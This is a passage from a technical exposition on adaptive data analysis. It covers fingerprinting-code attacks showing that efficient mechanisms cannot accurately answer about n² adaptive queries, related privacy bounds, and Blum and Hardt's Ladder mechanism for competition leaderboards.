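The third bound depends on how the code is made. Given a column's probability p, the customers' bits are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the sample points. With 500 untraced points, a column's average over them has at most about a 0.2% chance of being more than 1/12 away from p. The average over all 2000n points is even less likely to be that far from p. The expected share of unrepresentative columns is therefore below 1 in 200, and with n² columns the actual share almost certainly stays below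 1%.

Some unrepresentative columns are unavoidable, because the number of columns grows with n while the number of untraced points stays at 500. The analyst could make such columns vanishingly rare by stopping earlier, so that the number of untraced points also grows with n. But with m points left, the final query forces an error of only about 1/m, so the theorem would no longer hold for a constant margin.

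The proof therefore needs a code that still works when the answers are wrong in 1% of the columns, and Tardos's code does not. The members of a large group all agree in only a small share of that code's columns, roughly 1/√n for a group of n. A group that may break the marking assumption in 1% of all columns could break it in every column where its members agree and return a codeword of all 0s, which identifies nobody.

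Bun and colleagues fixed this by padding the code. For every real column they add two columns in which every customer has a 0 and two in which every customer has a 1, and then they shuffle all the columns. A group cannot tell a padding column from a real one in which its members agree, so any errors it makes fall on both kinds in proportion. Most of the real columns where the members agree therefore stay correct. The tracing algorithm discards the padding and applies a version of Tardos's scoring to the rest. The resulting code is five times as long as the unpadded one and tolerates errors in 1 of every 75 columns.

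The padding also makes plain sample averages inaccurate. Two fifths of the queries in each round equal 1 at every point not yet traced, so their true values are at least 0.9995. After r rounds, the sample average of such a query is only about 1 − r/n, because the r traced points count as 0. A tenth of the way through the attack, these averages are off by about 0.1. The attack needs its final query only against mechanisms that correct for the traced points.

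With the published constants, the attack is far from practical. For n = 1,000, Bun and colleagues' code for 2000n customers has at least about 3 × 10¹⁶ columns, and the analyst needs a new code in each of 500 rounds. Much of this length is unnecessary, because the code is built to withstand a group of all 2000n customers, while the mechanism never holds more than n points. Limiting the code to groups of n would shorten it by a factor of roughly four million. The theorem describes how the number of queries grows with n but doesn't give the number of submissions at which a particular test set fails.

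### Traitor tracing and Ullman's theorem on privacy

The combination of a fingerprinting code with encryption predates this proof. Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor introduced traitor tracing in 1994 for companies that broadcast encrypted content to subscribers, each of whom has a personal key. If some subscribers pool their keys to build an illegal decoder, a traitor-tracing scheme lets the company identify at least one of them by testing the decoder on specially made ciphertexts.

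In 2009 Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor and three co-authors connected these schemes to differential privacy. In their construction, the records of a data set are subscribers' keys, and each ciphertext defines a query for the share of records that decrypt it to 1. Anyone who can answer these queries accurately can decrypt the broadcast, so a published summary that gives accurate answers to all of them is a decoder. The company can trace this decoder to one of the records, which it could not do if the summary were differentially private.

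That argument covers a summary that answers every possible query, and it uses an exponentially large family of queries. In a 2013 conference paper, Ullman extended the argument to mechanisms that answer only a given list of queries. This was harder because such a mechanism can adjust each answer to the rest of the list, while a published summary is fixed. Ullman encrypted each customer's bits of a fingerprinting code under that customer's key, as a single round of Hardt and Ullman's attack also does. This gave the limit of about n² queries for efficient differentially private mechanisms, assuming only that one-way functions exist. The limit holds even if answers may be off by 0.49 and the analyst submits all the queries at once. Under a stronger assumption, Ullman proved the same for queries that six-layer circuits can compute.

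Tracing one record is enough to prove a theorem about privacy. The tracing algorithm must name some record with probability at least about 1/n. Differential privacy implies that it would name this record almost as often if the record were removed from the data, but with a secure code, the algorithm almost never accuses a customer outside the group.

A mechanism can reveal one record, or a hundred, and still give accurate answers about the distribution. Hardt and Ullman therefore had to trace almost the entire sample, which multiplies the number of queries by n. They took the idea of recovering the sample step by step from an attack on compressed summaries of data that Hardt and David Woodruff published in 2013. Steinke and Ullman later removed the extra factor of n with interactive fingerprinting codes, which do not have to restart after each traced point.

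### Accurate answers reveal the sample

The recovery rounds are also an attack on privacy. Hardt and Ullman define the attack as a game in which the analyst chooses 2n records and the mechanism receives a random half of them. After k adaptive queries, the analyst must name the records the mechanism holds. They call answering k adaptive queries blatantly non-private if some analyst can do this with at most n/100 mistakes against every efficient mechanism that answers accurately. A mechanism whose records can be recovered this way violates differential privacy and every other reasonable definition of privacy.

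Hardt and Ullman prove that any efficient mechanism that accurately answers n^(3+o(1)) adaptive queries is blatantly non-private. A mechanism is accurate here if every answer is within 1/300 of the sample average, the usual benchmark in research on privacy. The attack runs for 0.99n rounds and has no final query. Because traced records count as 0, the analyst multiplies the answers in round r by n/(n − r) to estimate the average over the untraced records. This factor reaches 100 by the last round, so an error of 1/300 becomes 1/3, the largest that the tracing algorithm allows.

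The same thing happens to mechanisms that are accurate on the distribution. In the original attack, an efficient mechanism whose answers stay within 1/12 of the truth through all the recovery rounds reveals all but 500 of its sample points. In both attacks, the analyst chooses the possible records and learns only which of them are in the sample, so the objection about analysts who know the distribution also applies here.

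Below about n² queries, an efficient mechanism can be both accurate and differentially private. From about n³ queries on, an accurate, efficient mechanism cannot protect even 1% of its records. In 2014 it was unknown whether an efficient mechanism without differential privacy could be accurate between these two limits.

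## 2015: Steinke and Ullman lower the limit to n²

Steinke and Ullman closed the gap between n² and n³. They proved that, if one-way functions exist, then for some constant c, no efficient mechanism with n records can accurately answer cn² adaptively chosen queries, whether or not it is differentially private. Their attack differs from Hardt and Ullman's mainly in its fingerprinting code. Both attacks encrypt the code, use it to trace sample points, and set later queries to 0 at every traced point.

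Hardt and Ullman's analyst starts a new code of about n² columns for each sample point, because a mechanism that copies one point's bits reveals nothing about the others. But the mechanism can copy those bits only until the analyst traces the point and sets its value to 0. After that, the mechanism has to base its answers on other points, which the analyst can trace with further columns of the same code. Restarting the code is therefore unnecessary, and it discards the evidence that earlier columns gave about the untraced points.

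Steinke and Ullman's analyst runs one code from start to finish and keeps a running score for every point. Each round that the mechanism answers accurately adds at least a constant, on average, to the combined score of the sample points. When a point's score passes a threshold of order n, the analyst traces the point, and its score stops growing on average. The combined score of the n sample points can therefore reach only order n², so the mechanism can answer accurately for only about n² rounds.

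### The interactive fingerprinting game

Amos Fiat and Tamir Tassa studied this kind of tracing in 2001 under the name dynamic traitor tracing. In their setting, a company sends out a stream of content, such as a television series, and finds illegal copies of each episode online before it sends the next. When the company identifies a pirate, it cancels that customer's subscription, and the remaining pirates can no longer use that customer's copies of new episodes.

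Steinke and Ullman define an interactive fingerprinting code through a game between the code and a group of n pirates among N customers. The group first chooses its members, and the code does not learn who they are. Then they play k rounds:

1. The code gives every customer a bit, either 1 or −1. These N bits form one column.
2. The group sees the bits of those members whom the code has not yet accused.
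3. The group answers 1 or −1.
4. The code may accuse any number of customers.

An answer is inconsistent if all N customers have the same bit and the group answers with the other one. The code succeeds if the group's answers are inconsistent in more than a share η of the rounds and the code accuses at most a share ρ of the innocent customers. It must succeed with high probability against every strategy, including those that need unlimited computing power.

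This definition implies that a code must accuse the whole group to force inconsistent answers. A group with even one unaccused member can copy that member's bit in every round and never be inconsistent.

Consistency here depends on the bits of all N customers. Under the marking assumption of ordinary fingerprinting codes, a group must answer 1 whenever all its own members have a 1. In the interactive game, the group may still answer −1 in that case if some customer outside it has a −1. This looser rule makes things harder for the code, but it matches the requirement that an accurate mechanism be right about the distribution. Steinke and Ullman therefore need neither a separate comparison between the untraced sample points and the distribution nor a final query.

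### The construction

The following numbers are for a code that has to force only one inconsistent answer (η = 0). In each round, the code does this:

1. With probability 3/8 it gives every customer a 1, and with probability 3/8 it gives every customer a −1.
2. Otherwise it draws a probability p between 1/(8n) and 1 − 1/(8n), with density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). It then gives each customer a 1 with probability p, independently. To draw p, it picks a uniformly random angle in a suitable range and squares its sine.
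3. After the group answers a, the code adds a·φ(c) to the score of each customer, where c is the customer's bit, φ(1) = √((1 − p)/p) and φ(−1) = −√(p/(1 − p)). In a constant round no score changes.
4. It accuses every customer whose score exceeds a threshold T.

This is Tardos's scoring rule, except that it also counts the rounds in which the group answers −1, with the signs reversed. Rare bits change a customer's score more than common ones. If p = 0.01 and the group answers 1, a customer with a 1 gains about 10 points and a customer with a −1 loses about 0.1. The rule weights them this way because a group has little reason to answer 1 unless it contains one of the few customers with a 1.

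The columns do not depend on the group's answers, which the code uses only to decide whom to accuse. In the attack on a mechanism, the analyst therefore adapts only by setting queries to 0 at newly accused points. The attack accuses at most about 3n points in total, so the analyst adapts at most about 3n times.

In 2005, Tassa gave the first code for this version of the game, with two possible symbols per round. Its length grows as n⁴, apart from logarithms, according to *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011), by Thijs Laarhoven and four co-authors. That paper lowered the length to about n² log N by making Tardos's code interactive. Steinke and Ullman use a close variant of this interactive code with a new analysis. Its length is of order n², without the logarithm, because it may accuse a small constant share of the innocent customers. A company could hardly cancel the subscriptions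 of one innocent customer in a thousand, but for the analyst a false accusation only means that later queries are 0 at one more point outside the sample.

### Why the code accuses few innocent customers

The group never sees an innocent customer's bits, so that customer's score is a random walk whose steps have mean 0 and variance at most 1, as in Tardos's code. After k rounds, the score is typically within about √k of zero.

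The code checks the score after every round, so the walk must stay below T throughout, not only at the end. Steinke and Ullman use Etemadi's inequality, which bounds the largest value of a random walk using bounds on its value at single times, but with a threshold four times as high. The steps can be large when p is close to 0 or 1, because φ is large there, but restricting p to the range above keeps every step below √(8n).

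With T of order √(k·log(1/ρ)), each innocent customer is accused with probability at most ρ/2. Given the group's members and the values of p, accusations of different innocent customers are independent, so the chance that more than a fraction ρ of them are accused shrinks exponentially with ρN.

### Why consistent answers raise the group's total score

Suppose for now that the group always answers 1 when all its members have a 1, and −1 when they all have a −1. In a given round, its strategy is some function f that turns its n bits into an answer. Let g(p) be the average answer when each bit is 1 with probability p. Then g(0) = −1 and g(1) = 1.

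If m of the n members have a 1, the probability of their bits is pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. The derivative of its logarithm with respect to p is m/p − (n − m)/(1 − p), which equals the sum of the members' φ values divided by √(p(1 − p)). It follows that

E[ f(c)·(φ(c₁) + … + φ(cₙ)) ] = g′(p)·√(p(1 − p)).

The left-hand side is the average number of points that the group gains in the round. If p could take any value between 0 and 1, its density would be 1/(π√(p(1 − p))). Averaging over p then cancels the square root and leaves

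(1/π)·∫ g′(p) dp = (g(1) − g(0))/π = 2/π,

or about 0.64 points per round. Steinke and Ullman derive the first identity by Fourier analysis for biased bits, which gives a shorter proof than Tardos's original one.

The group gains 0.64 points in total under every strategy of this kind, whether it always copies one member, who then gets all the points, or takes a majority vote, which spreads them evenly. The unusual density of p is chosen so that the group cannot lower this total by reacting differently to common and rare bits. Cutting off the range of p at 1/(8n) lowers the gain slightly, because g has not quite reached −1 and 1 at the ends of the range, but the gain is still at least 1.5/π, or about 0.48 points per round.

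### The constant rounds

The game does not force the group to answer 1 when all its members have a 1. The attack has N = 2000n customers, so even a column with p = 1/(8n) has about 250 customers with a 1. Ordinary columns are almost never constant, so either answer is consistent in them. Without constant rounds, a group could ignore its bits, answer 1 every time, and never gain a point on average.

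In a constant round this strategy fails half the time, and the group cannot tell a constant round from an ordinary one in which its members' bits happen to agree. If the group answers −1 whenever all its visible bits are 1, it avoids some points in the ordinary rounds, which make up a quarter of all rounds. But that answer is inconsistent in the three eighths of rounds where the column is constantly 1. Steinke and Ullman add a penalty to the group's score for each inconsistent answer and show that the sum grows by at least 0.119 per round on average, whatever the group does.

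Bun and colleagues' padded code tolerates errors in 1 of every 75 columns, while Steinke and Ullman's tolerates errors in any fraction η < 1/2 of them. Their code uses more columns and raises the probabilities of an all-1 column and an all-(−1) column to 3/8 + η/4 each. One half is the limit because a group that always answers 1 is inconsistent only on all-(−1) columns, which make up less than half of the total.

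### How the two bounds collide

After the code accuses a member, the group no longer sees that member's bits, and the member's score becomes a random walk like an innocent customer's. Each member's score therefore ends at about T or lower, so the group's total ends at about nT or lower. Consistent answers raise that total by at least 0.119 per round.

Steinke and Ullman set T to about 53,000n and k to about 4 million n² for ρ = 1/1000. If the group were consistent in every round, its total would average about 480,000n². The proof subtracts a third of this to allow for random variation, which gives a lower bound of 320,000n². For the upper bound, it uses 3nT, or about 160,000n². The lower bound is still twice the upper bound, so except with a tiny probability the group must have been inconsistent in at least one round. In an average run, the code needs only about a ninth of the rounds to push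 the total past nT, so the remaining rounds are a safety margin.

### The theorem

To attack a mechanism, the analyst runs the code and treats the mechanism's answers as the group's. The customers are the 2000n possible records, and the pirates are the records in the sample. In each round the analyst encrypts the column, asks for the average of the encrypted bits, and rounds the mechanism's answer to 1 or −1. With ρ = 1/1000, the code accuses at most 2n records outside the sample and n inside it. Setting the queries to 0 at those records changes the true answers by at most 3n/2000n, or 0.0015.

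If a column is 1 everywhere, the true answer is therefore at least 0.9985. Any answer within 0.99 of it is positive and rounds to 1, so an accurate mechanism gives consistent answers. An efficient mechanism cannot use the encrypted bits outside its sample, for the same reason as in Hardt and Ullman's proof. It is therefore in the same position as the group and loses the game.

If one-way functions exist, then for every η < 1/2 there is a number k of order n²/(1/2 − η)⁴ such that no efficient mechanism with n records can accurately answer k adaptively chosen queries with values in [−1, 1] against every analyst. Accurately means that, with probability at least 1/2, at least a share 1 − η of the answers are within 0.99 of the truth. The conditions on the record length d are the same as in Hardt and Ullman's theorem.

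Neither number could be improved much. A mechanism that always answers 0 is never off by more than 1, without looking at any data. A mechanism that tosses a coin between 0.01 and −0.01 is, on average, within 0.99 of the truth on at least half of the queries. The theorem therefore rules out almost every mechanism that does better than guessing, whereas Hardt and Ullman's theorem applied only to mechanisms with an error below 1/2000 on every query.

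Risks lie between 0 and 1, so the error of 0.99 becomes 0.495, just below the 0.5 that a mechanism guarantees by always answering one half. A query that is 0 at the accused records corresponds to a loss of one half, but a classifier's loss on a single record is either 0 or 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Size Limits of Adaptive Pauli Prediction*, a paper on the quantum version of the problem, therefore set the query to 1 at those records. This at most doubles the shift of 0.0015, so the argument still works, and the queries then take only two values.

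### The constants

Apart from rounding, the published length of the code is

k = 64·(6πn/(1/2 − η)²)²·ln(32/ρ).

For η = 0 and ρ = 1/1000, the bracket is 24πn, or about 75.4n. The logarithm is 10.4, which Steinke and Ullman round up to 11. This gives 64 × 75.4² × 11, or about 4 million, times n². The length rises steeply when the analyst wants to defeat mechanisms that may give more wrong answers:

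| Share of wrong answers the mechanism may give | Queries in the attack | Queries for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million × n² | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| A quarter | 64 million × n² | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 40% | 2.5 billion × n² | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

At a million queries per second, the shortest of these attacks on 10,000 records would take almost 13 years, and each query would contain 20 million ciphertexts. For n = 1,000, the published constants give 4 × 10¹² queries, down from at least 1.5 × 10¹⁹ for Hardt and Ullman's attack.

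Most of the factor of 4 million comes from loose bounds in the proof. An innocent customer's score changes only in the ordinary rounds, so its standard deviation after all k rounds is about 1,000n. The accusation threshold is 53,000n, or about 53 standard deviations, although a little over 3 would keep the chance of a false accusation near 1 in 1,000. Etemadi's inequality alone makes the code 16 times as long.

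Codes designed only for catching pirates are much shorter. *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (2012) gives (π²/2)·n²·ln(N/ε) as the optimal length of a symmetric version of Tardos's code for large groups, where ε bounds the chance of accusing an innocent customer. It reports the same length for an interactive version. With n = 10,000, N = 2000n and ε = 0.05, this is about 100n². The formula is for groups that obey the marking assumption for their own bits, which a mechanism need not do, so it is only a rough guide to how much shorter the attack might become.

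For a test set of 10,000 records, the theorem leaves a wide range of query counts unresolved. Splitting the records into fresh blocks guarantees 28 adaptive risk estimates to within 10 points. The attack that defeats every efficient mechanism needs 4 × 10¹⁴ queries, or perhaps 10¹⁰ with better constants. The proof gives no reason to expect a mechanism to fail on a few thousand queries, but it does not guarantee success either. Particular mechanisms can fail much earlier, as plain sample averages do after 1,000 queries in the majority-vote attack.

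The theorem also applies to small samples, however. Wang and colleagues calculated that a version tolerating wrong answers in a quarter of the rounds has a failure probability below 1/3 for samples of ten or more records. Even for samples that small, the attack is too long to be practical.

### Very long records and unlimited computing power

The attack needs an efficient mechanism only because it uses encryption, since there is no limit on the group's computing power in the fingerprinting game. Like Hardt and Ullman, Steinke and Ullman remove this condition by using a one-time pad, which makes the theorem unconditional. They prove that, for some k of order n², no mechanism with n records can answer k adaptive queries with the accuracy described above when d is at least k. In Hardt and Ullman's theorem, k and d were both about n³.

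With the published constants, the theorem covers a sample of 100 records only if each record has at least 4 × 10¹⁰ bits, so it does not yet apply to the genetic studies that Hardt and Ullman had in mind.

Wang and colleagues show that the hard queries can be very simple in this case. The first part of customer i's record is 2000n bits, all 0 except for a 1 at position i. The second part is k random key bits, one per round. A query selects some positions and tests whether the number of 1s among them is odd. In round j, the analyst selects the j-th key bit. It also selects position i in the first part exactly when customer i's code bit, written as 0 or 1, differs from that customer's j-th key bit. On customer i's record, the key bit then cancels, leaving the code bit. A mechanism without that record receives only a random selection of positions.

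So the problem is hard even when the classifiers only compute the parity of a set of yes/no attributes and contain no encryption circuit, provided that the records are long and the distribution consists of such keys.

Using the same construction, Wang and colleagues prove that any mechanism answering k queries on records of length d needs at least a constant times √min(d, k) records for a small constant error. Private multiplicative weights needs about √d·log k. For a constant error and k between d and any fixed power of d, the two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors.

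### How closely the limits match

For a constant error α, the theorem determines how many adaptive queries an efficient mechanism can answer, up to constants and logarithmic factors, because adding Gaussian noise to sample averages already answers about n² of them. Since this Gaussian mechanism is differentially private, Steinke and Ullman conclude that an efficient mechanism may as well be differentially private in the worst case.

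The same change of code improves the theorem on privacy. If an efficient mechanism answers a constant multiple of n² adaptive queries accurately on its own sample, an analyst who knows the 2n candidate records can identify at least 99% of the records in the sample. This holds even if the mechanism is accurate on only slightly more than half of the queries. The earlier theorem needed about n³ queries. The new requirement of about n² matches the number that a differentially private mechanism can answer.

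The limits match less closely when α is small, because the attack shows only that n² queries are too many, while the Gaussian mechanism's guarantee covers about α⁴n². Wang and colleagues reduce the upper limit by mixing the hard distribution with a dummy record on which every query equals 1, leaving the hard records only a 2α share of the weight. An error of α on the mixture then corresponds to an error of 1/2 on the hard part, and only about 2αn of the mechanism's n records are useful. For sufficiently long records, this limits every mechanism to the order of α²n² queries.

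*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) cites a recent mechanism by Lyu that needs about √k/α + 1/α⁴ records to answer k queries with error α, instead of about √k/α², ignoring logarithms. When n is well above 1/α⁴, the mechanism can answer about α²n² queries, which matches the limit set by the diluted attack. For a million records and α = 0.1, this raises the number of queries from about 10⁸ to about 10¹⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms.

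### Later uses of the code

Interactive fingerprinting codes can also be used to attack linear sketches. A linear sketch compresses a long vector to r numbers, each a fixed weighted sum of its entries, from which an algorithm estimates some property of the vector. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust ℓ₀ Estimation for Linear Sketches*, attack sketches that estimate the number of nonzero entries. If the sketch simply stores r of the entries, finding them is the fingerprinting game, which the code solves in about r² queries. For arbitrary integer sketches, the attack finds the entries on which the sketch depends strongly, sets them to zero in later queries, and succeeds after about r⁸ queries. *One Attack to Rule Them All* (2024) proves quadratic bounds for a class of sketches that count distinct items. Cohen and Stemmer use a different attack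 to prove a limit of about r² queries for sketches that estimate the length of a vector.

In quantum physics, the sample consists of copies of an unknown state, and a query asks for the average result of some measurement. About log k copies are enough to predict the averages of k measurements of many kinds if the experimenter fixes all k in advance. In *Predicting adaptively chosen observables in quantum systems*, Huang, Lewis and colleagues (2024) represented the code's customers as quantum states and proved that adaptive choice raises this to about √k copies for two common classes of measurements, if the system is large enough. They also found efficient algorithms that match this bound. For one of the classes, the Pauli measurements, their proof of the bound required about k^1.5 qubits. The parity construction of Wang and colleagues reduces this to about k.

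## 2015 to 2017: Mechanisms that answer less

The hardness theorems cover mechanisms that must answer every query accurately, which a competition does not require. When a team submits a classifier that is worse than its previous best, the team keeps its place in the ranking, so the leaderboard does not have to estimate the new classifier's risk. In 2015 Blum and Hardt used this observation to define a weaker form of accuracy. They also found an efficient mechanism that, for any constant error, meets this definition for a number of adaptive submissions exponential in n.

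### Leaderboard accuracy

Let f₁, f₂, …, fₖ be the submitted classifiers in order, and let rₜ be the number that the mechanism reports after the t-th submission. Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as

max over t ≤ k of | rₜ − min over i ≤ t of R(fᵢ) |.

A mechanism has leaderboard accuracy α if this error is at most α with high probability against every analyst. The only change to the accuracy game is that rₜ must be close to the lowest risk so far rather than to the risk of fₜ.

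This change alone does not fix the usual way of scoring. If the mechanism reports the lowest empirical risk so far, the final classifier of the majority-vote attack takes the lead, and the leaderboard error is as large as the ordinary error. The mechanism must also release less information.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, has one parameter, a step size η.

1. It sets r₀ to infinity, so that the first submission always receives a score.
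2. When classifier fₜ arrives, it computes the empirical risk R_S(fₜ).
3. If R_S(fₜ) is lower than rₜ₋₁ − η, it rounds R_S(fₜ) to the nearest multiple of η and reports the result as rₜ.
4. Otherwise it reports rₜ₋₁ again.

If the step is 0.05 and the current best is 0.30, a classifier with a sample loss of 0.27 gets 0.30, and one with 0.243 gets 0.25. The step also sets the precision of the scores. In an example from *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), a loss of 0.8763 becomes 0.9 with a step of 0.1, 0.88 with a step of 0.01, and 0.876 with a step of 0.001.

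Every update after the first lowers the reported value by at least η, and the value stays between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/η + 1 updates, however many classifiers the analyst submits. For η = 0.05, the limit is 21.

### Counting the transcripts

The proof of the Ladder's guarantee uses the same tree argument as the proof for plain sample averages, but the Ladder has far fewer than (n + 1)ᵏ possible sequences of answers.

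1. Fix the analyst's rule for choosing classifiers. The reports so far then determine the next submission.
2. To write down all the reports, it is enough to list the rounds in which the Ladder updated and the value it released in each. In every other round it repeated the previous value.
3. There are at most 1/η + 1 updates, each in one of k rounds and with one of about 1/η values. Blum and Hardt's encoding shows that the tree has at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) members.
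4. The tree does not depend on the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the probability that any classifier in it has a sample loss more than τ away from its risk is at most 2·(4k/η)^(1/η + 2)·exp(−2τ²n).
5. If no classifier strays that far, the reported value is within η of the lowest sample loss so far, and so within τ + η of the lowest risk.

For n = 10,000, k = 1,000 and a step of 0.05, the tree shrinks from about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ members to about 10¹⁰⁸.

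For the probability in step 4 to be small, τ must be about √(log(k/η)/(ηn)). A smaller step size η allows more updates, which raises τ. The two are equal when η is about (log(kn)/n)^⅓. This gives the theorem that, with high probability, the Ladder's leaderboard error is of order (log(kn)/n)^⅓.

For n = 10,000 and k = 100,000, this expression is about 0.13, while √(log k/n), the order of the error when all classifiers are fixed in advance, is about 0.03. With the constants from the proof and 95% confidence, the best step is about 0.06 and the error bound is 18 points, compared with 2.8 points for classifiers fixed in advance. This guarantee is weak for a test set of this size, but it improves quickly with more data. About 59,000 records are enough for a 10-point margin after 100,000 submissions, and 150,000 records are enough for the same margin after more than 10¹⁵. With 150,000 records,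 the best formula for the Gaussian mechanism covers only a little over 300 queries, although the mechanism answers each one accurately.

The Ladder's guarantee comes mainly from the rounds in which the analyst receives no new number, and the rounding contributes little. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* presents the Ladder without rounding, so a released score can take n + 1 values. At n = 10,000 and k = 100,000, omitting the rounding raises τ by less than a fifth.

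### Why the hardness proofs do not apply

Hardt and Ullman's attack fails against the Ladder when the analyst submits the columns of the fingerprinting code as queries. Two fifths of the columns in the padded code are 0 for every customer, and such a column, used as a classifier, has a loss of 0 on every record. The Ladder reports 0 when the first of these columns arrives, usually within the first few submissions, and every later answer is also 0 because no submission can have a lower loss.

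The tracing algorithm needs answers that are right in all but 1% of the columns. It now receives a string of 0s, which is wrong in every column where all customers have a 1, so it cannot use these answers to identify a sample point. The 0s are still correct answers for the Ladder, which only has to report the lowest risk so far, and that risk is 0. The final query also fails, because the lowest risk is 0 whether the query's true value is 0 or a little above 0.0015.

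Leaving out the columns of 0s would not help the analyst much, because a round of the attack has about n² columns and the Ladder would give a new answer to at most 1/η + 1 of them. The theorem still holds for the Ladder, which is efficient and answers most of these queries inaccurately.

### Several teams and several accounts

A full leaderboard shows one score per team. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each team or for each rank. Only the first option requires that nobody enter under several names.

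M accounts, each with its own Ladder, can receive M times as many updates as one account, which multiplies the exponent in the number of possible transcripts by M. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a single Ladder needs about 1/α³ records for an error of α, and M accounts need about M/α³, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). Honest teams that read each other's scores raise the same problem, because the number of possible transcripts depends only on how many new scores reach the people choosing the next classifiers. In the worst case, a public leaderboard with 200 teams needs 200 times as much data as a private one for a single team.

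### The parameter-free version and the Kaggle data

An organiser would have to choose η before knowing how good the submissions will be. Blum and Hardt therefore gave a version that computes the step from the losses. It stores the n individual losses of the best classifier so far. When a new classifier arrives, it computes the standard deviation s of the differences between the two classifiers' losses on each example. If the new classifier's sample loss is lower than the stored classifier's by more than s/√n, it updates and reports the new loss rounded to a multiple of 1/n.

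Since s/√n is the standard error of the difference, this amounts to a one-sided paired t-test at a significance level of about 0.15. The step is smaller when the two classifiers are more similar. On 10,000 records, if exactly one of them is right on 4% of the records, s is about 0.2 and the new classifier has to get about 20 more records right than the old one. If that share is 50%, it has to get about 70 more right.

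Blum and Hardt describe their use of the test as heuristic, because the classifiers depend on the sample and the mechanism repeats the test many times without correcting for the repetition. Counting transcripts gives only a weak guarantee for steps this small. With a fixed step of 1/√n, there can be √n updates, and the error bound is about n^(−¼), ignoring logarithmic factors.

In simulations the parameter-free version did much better than that. Blum and Hardt ran their attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, adapting it to the Ladder so that the final vote used only the random classifiers that had improved the score. The resulting bias was no larger than the deviation expected for the best of k random classifiers. Few classifiers reach the vote, because the t-th random classifier is the best so far with probability 1/t. Even with no minimum step, only about seven of 1,000 random classifiers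 set a new record on average.

Blum and Hardt also replayed a Kaggle competition, Photo Quality Prediction, in which 200 teams had made 1,830 submissions. Kaggle had used 3,600 of the 12,000 test records for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one, which decides the final ranking. They processed 1,785 of the submissions with the parameter-free Ladder and recomputed both leaderboards. The 6th and 8th places swapped in the private top ten, and the 5th, 6th and 7th places changed order in the public top ten.

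These changes are smaller than the noise in the ranking. Blum and Hardt used the private data to test the leading submission on the public leaderboard against each of the next nine. After correction for multiple tests, only the submissions ranked 8th and 9th differed significantly from the leader. The competition had also shown little overfitting, as public losses were slightly higher than private ones. The replay is therefore evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary ranking, but it could not show a benefit because there was almost no overfitting to prevent.

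The proof also suggests why such competitions may go well without a Ladder. If participants respond only to scores that are clearly better than the previous best, their choices depend on the same few numbers that the Ladder would have released. Blum and Hardt point out that such participants are effectively simulating the Ladder.

### The randomised Ladder

Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* lowered the error from about n^(−⅓) to about n^(−0.4) by adding Laplace noise to the Ladder.

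1. The mechanism starts with r₀ = 1 and draws a noise value for the threshold.
2. For each classifier, it adds fresh noise to the sample loss and compares the result with rₜ₋₁ − η plus the threshold noise.
3. If the noisy loss is lower, it reports the sample loss with new noise and redraws the threshold noise.
4. Otherwise it repeats rₜ₋₁.

The comparison in step 2 is the noisy test from private multiplicative weights, so only the updates use much of the privacy budget. If each update uses ε, then B updates use about ε√B, and every submitted classifier's sample loss is within about 18ε√B of its risk.

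Both exponents follow from the earlier error formulas, √(k/n) for plain sample averages and k^¼/√n for the Gaussian mechanism. In a Ladder with step α, the number of answers that matter is the number of updates, about 1/α. Replacing k with 1/α gives two equations:

- Without noise, α = √(1/(αn)), so α = n^(−⅓).
- With noise, α = (1/α)^¼/√n, so α = n^(−⅖).

Hardt's bound with logarithms is of order (log k)^⅖·(log(kn))^⅕/n^⅖. The table compares it with the other bounds for 100,000 submissions, leaving out constants.

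| Records n | Classifiers fixed in advance | Ladder | Randomised Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1 million | 0.0034 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 100 million | 0.00034 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 |

At 10,000 records the improvement is negligible, and once the constants in the proof are included, the new bound is worse than the original Ladder's. With Hardt's parameters, the bound for 100,000 submissions falls to 10 points only at about 70 million records, while the original Ladder's bound does so at about 59,000. Hardt chose the parameters to prove the theorem and warns that they may not suit practical use.

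### From leaderboards back to general queries

Hardt proved that reducing the error to about 1/√n, the rate for classifiers fixed in advance, would also solve a harder problem. Any mechanism with leaderboard error α/2 on 1/α² classifiers can be turned into one that answers 1/(3α) adaptive queries, each to within α.

The conversion makes each query the new best. Let c be the last value the leaderboard mechanism reported, or 1/2 at the start, and let g be a query with values between 0 and 1.

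1. Submit a classifier whose loss on each record is c + g/2. Its risk is c + g(D)/2, which does not beat c.
2. Submit further classifiers, lowering the loss everywhere by another α/2 each time.
3. Stop when the reported value r is clearly lower than c. If the total reduction is iα/2, then r is close to c − iα/2 + g(D)/2.
4. Solve for g(D), which gives the answer 2(r − c) + iα.

An error of α/2 in r becomes an error of α in the answer. Each query lowers the best value by at most 3α/2, and the search begins at 1/2, so 1/(3α) queries are possible. For α = 0.02, that is 16 queries, which take at most 2,500 submissions in total. The losses can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so the "classifiers" are more general than rules that are right or wrong on each record.

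If a leaderboard mechanism had an error of about 1/√n, the conversion would answer about 33 adaptive queries on 10,000 records to within about 1 point, ignoring constant factors. By the same rough estimate, the Gaussian mechanism's error for 33 queries is about 2.4 points, and in 2017 nobody knew how to do better when the number of queries grows as a fixed power of n. Improving on the n^(−0.4) error for leaderboards would therefore also improve the best known error for adaptive queries in general.

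The conversion shows that better leaderboards would be hard to find, but not that they are impossible. Hardt conjectured that the optimal leaderboard error is 1/√n. The hardness proofs of Hardt, Steinke and Ullman do not settle this conjecture, because their attacks need at least n² queries and the conversion yields far fewer than n.

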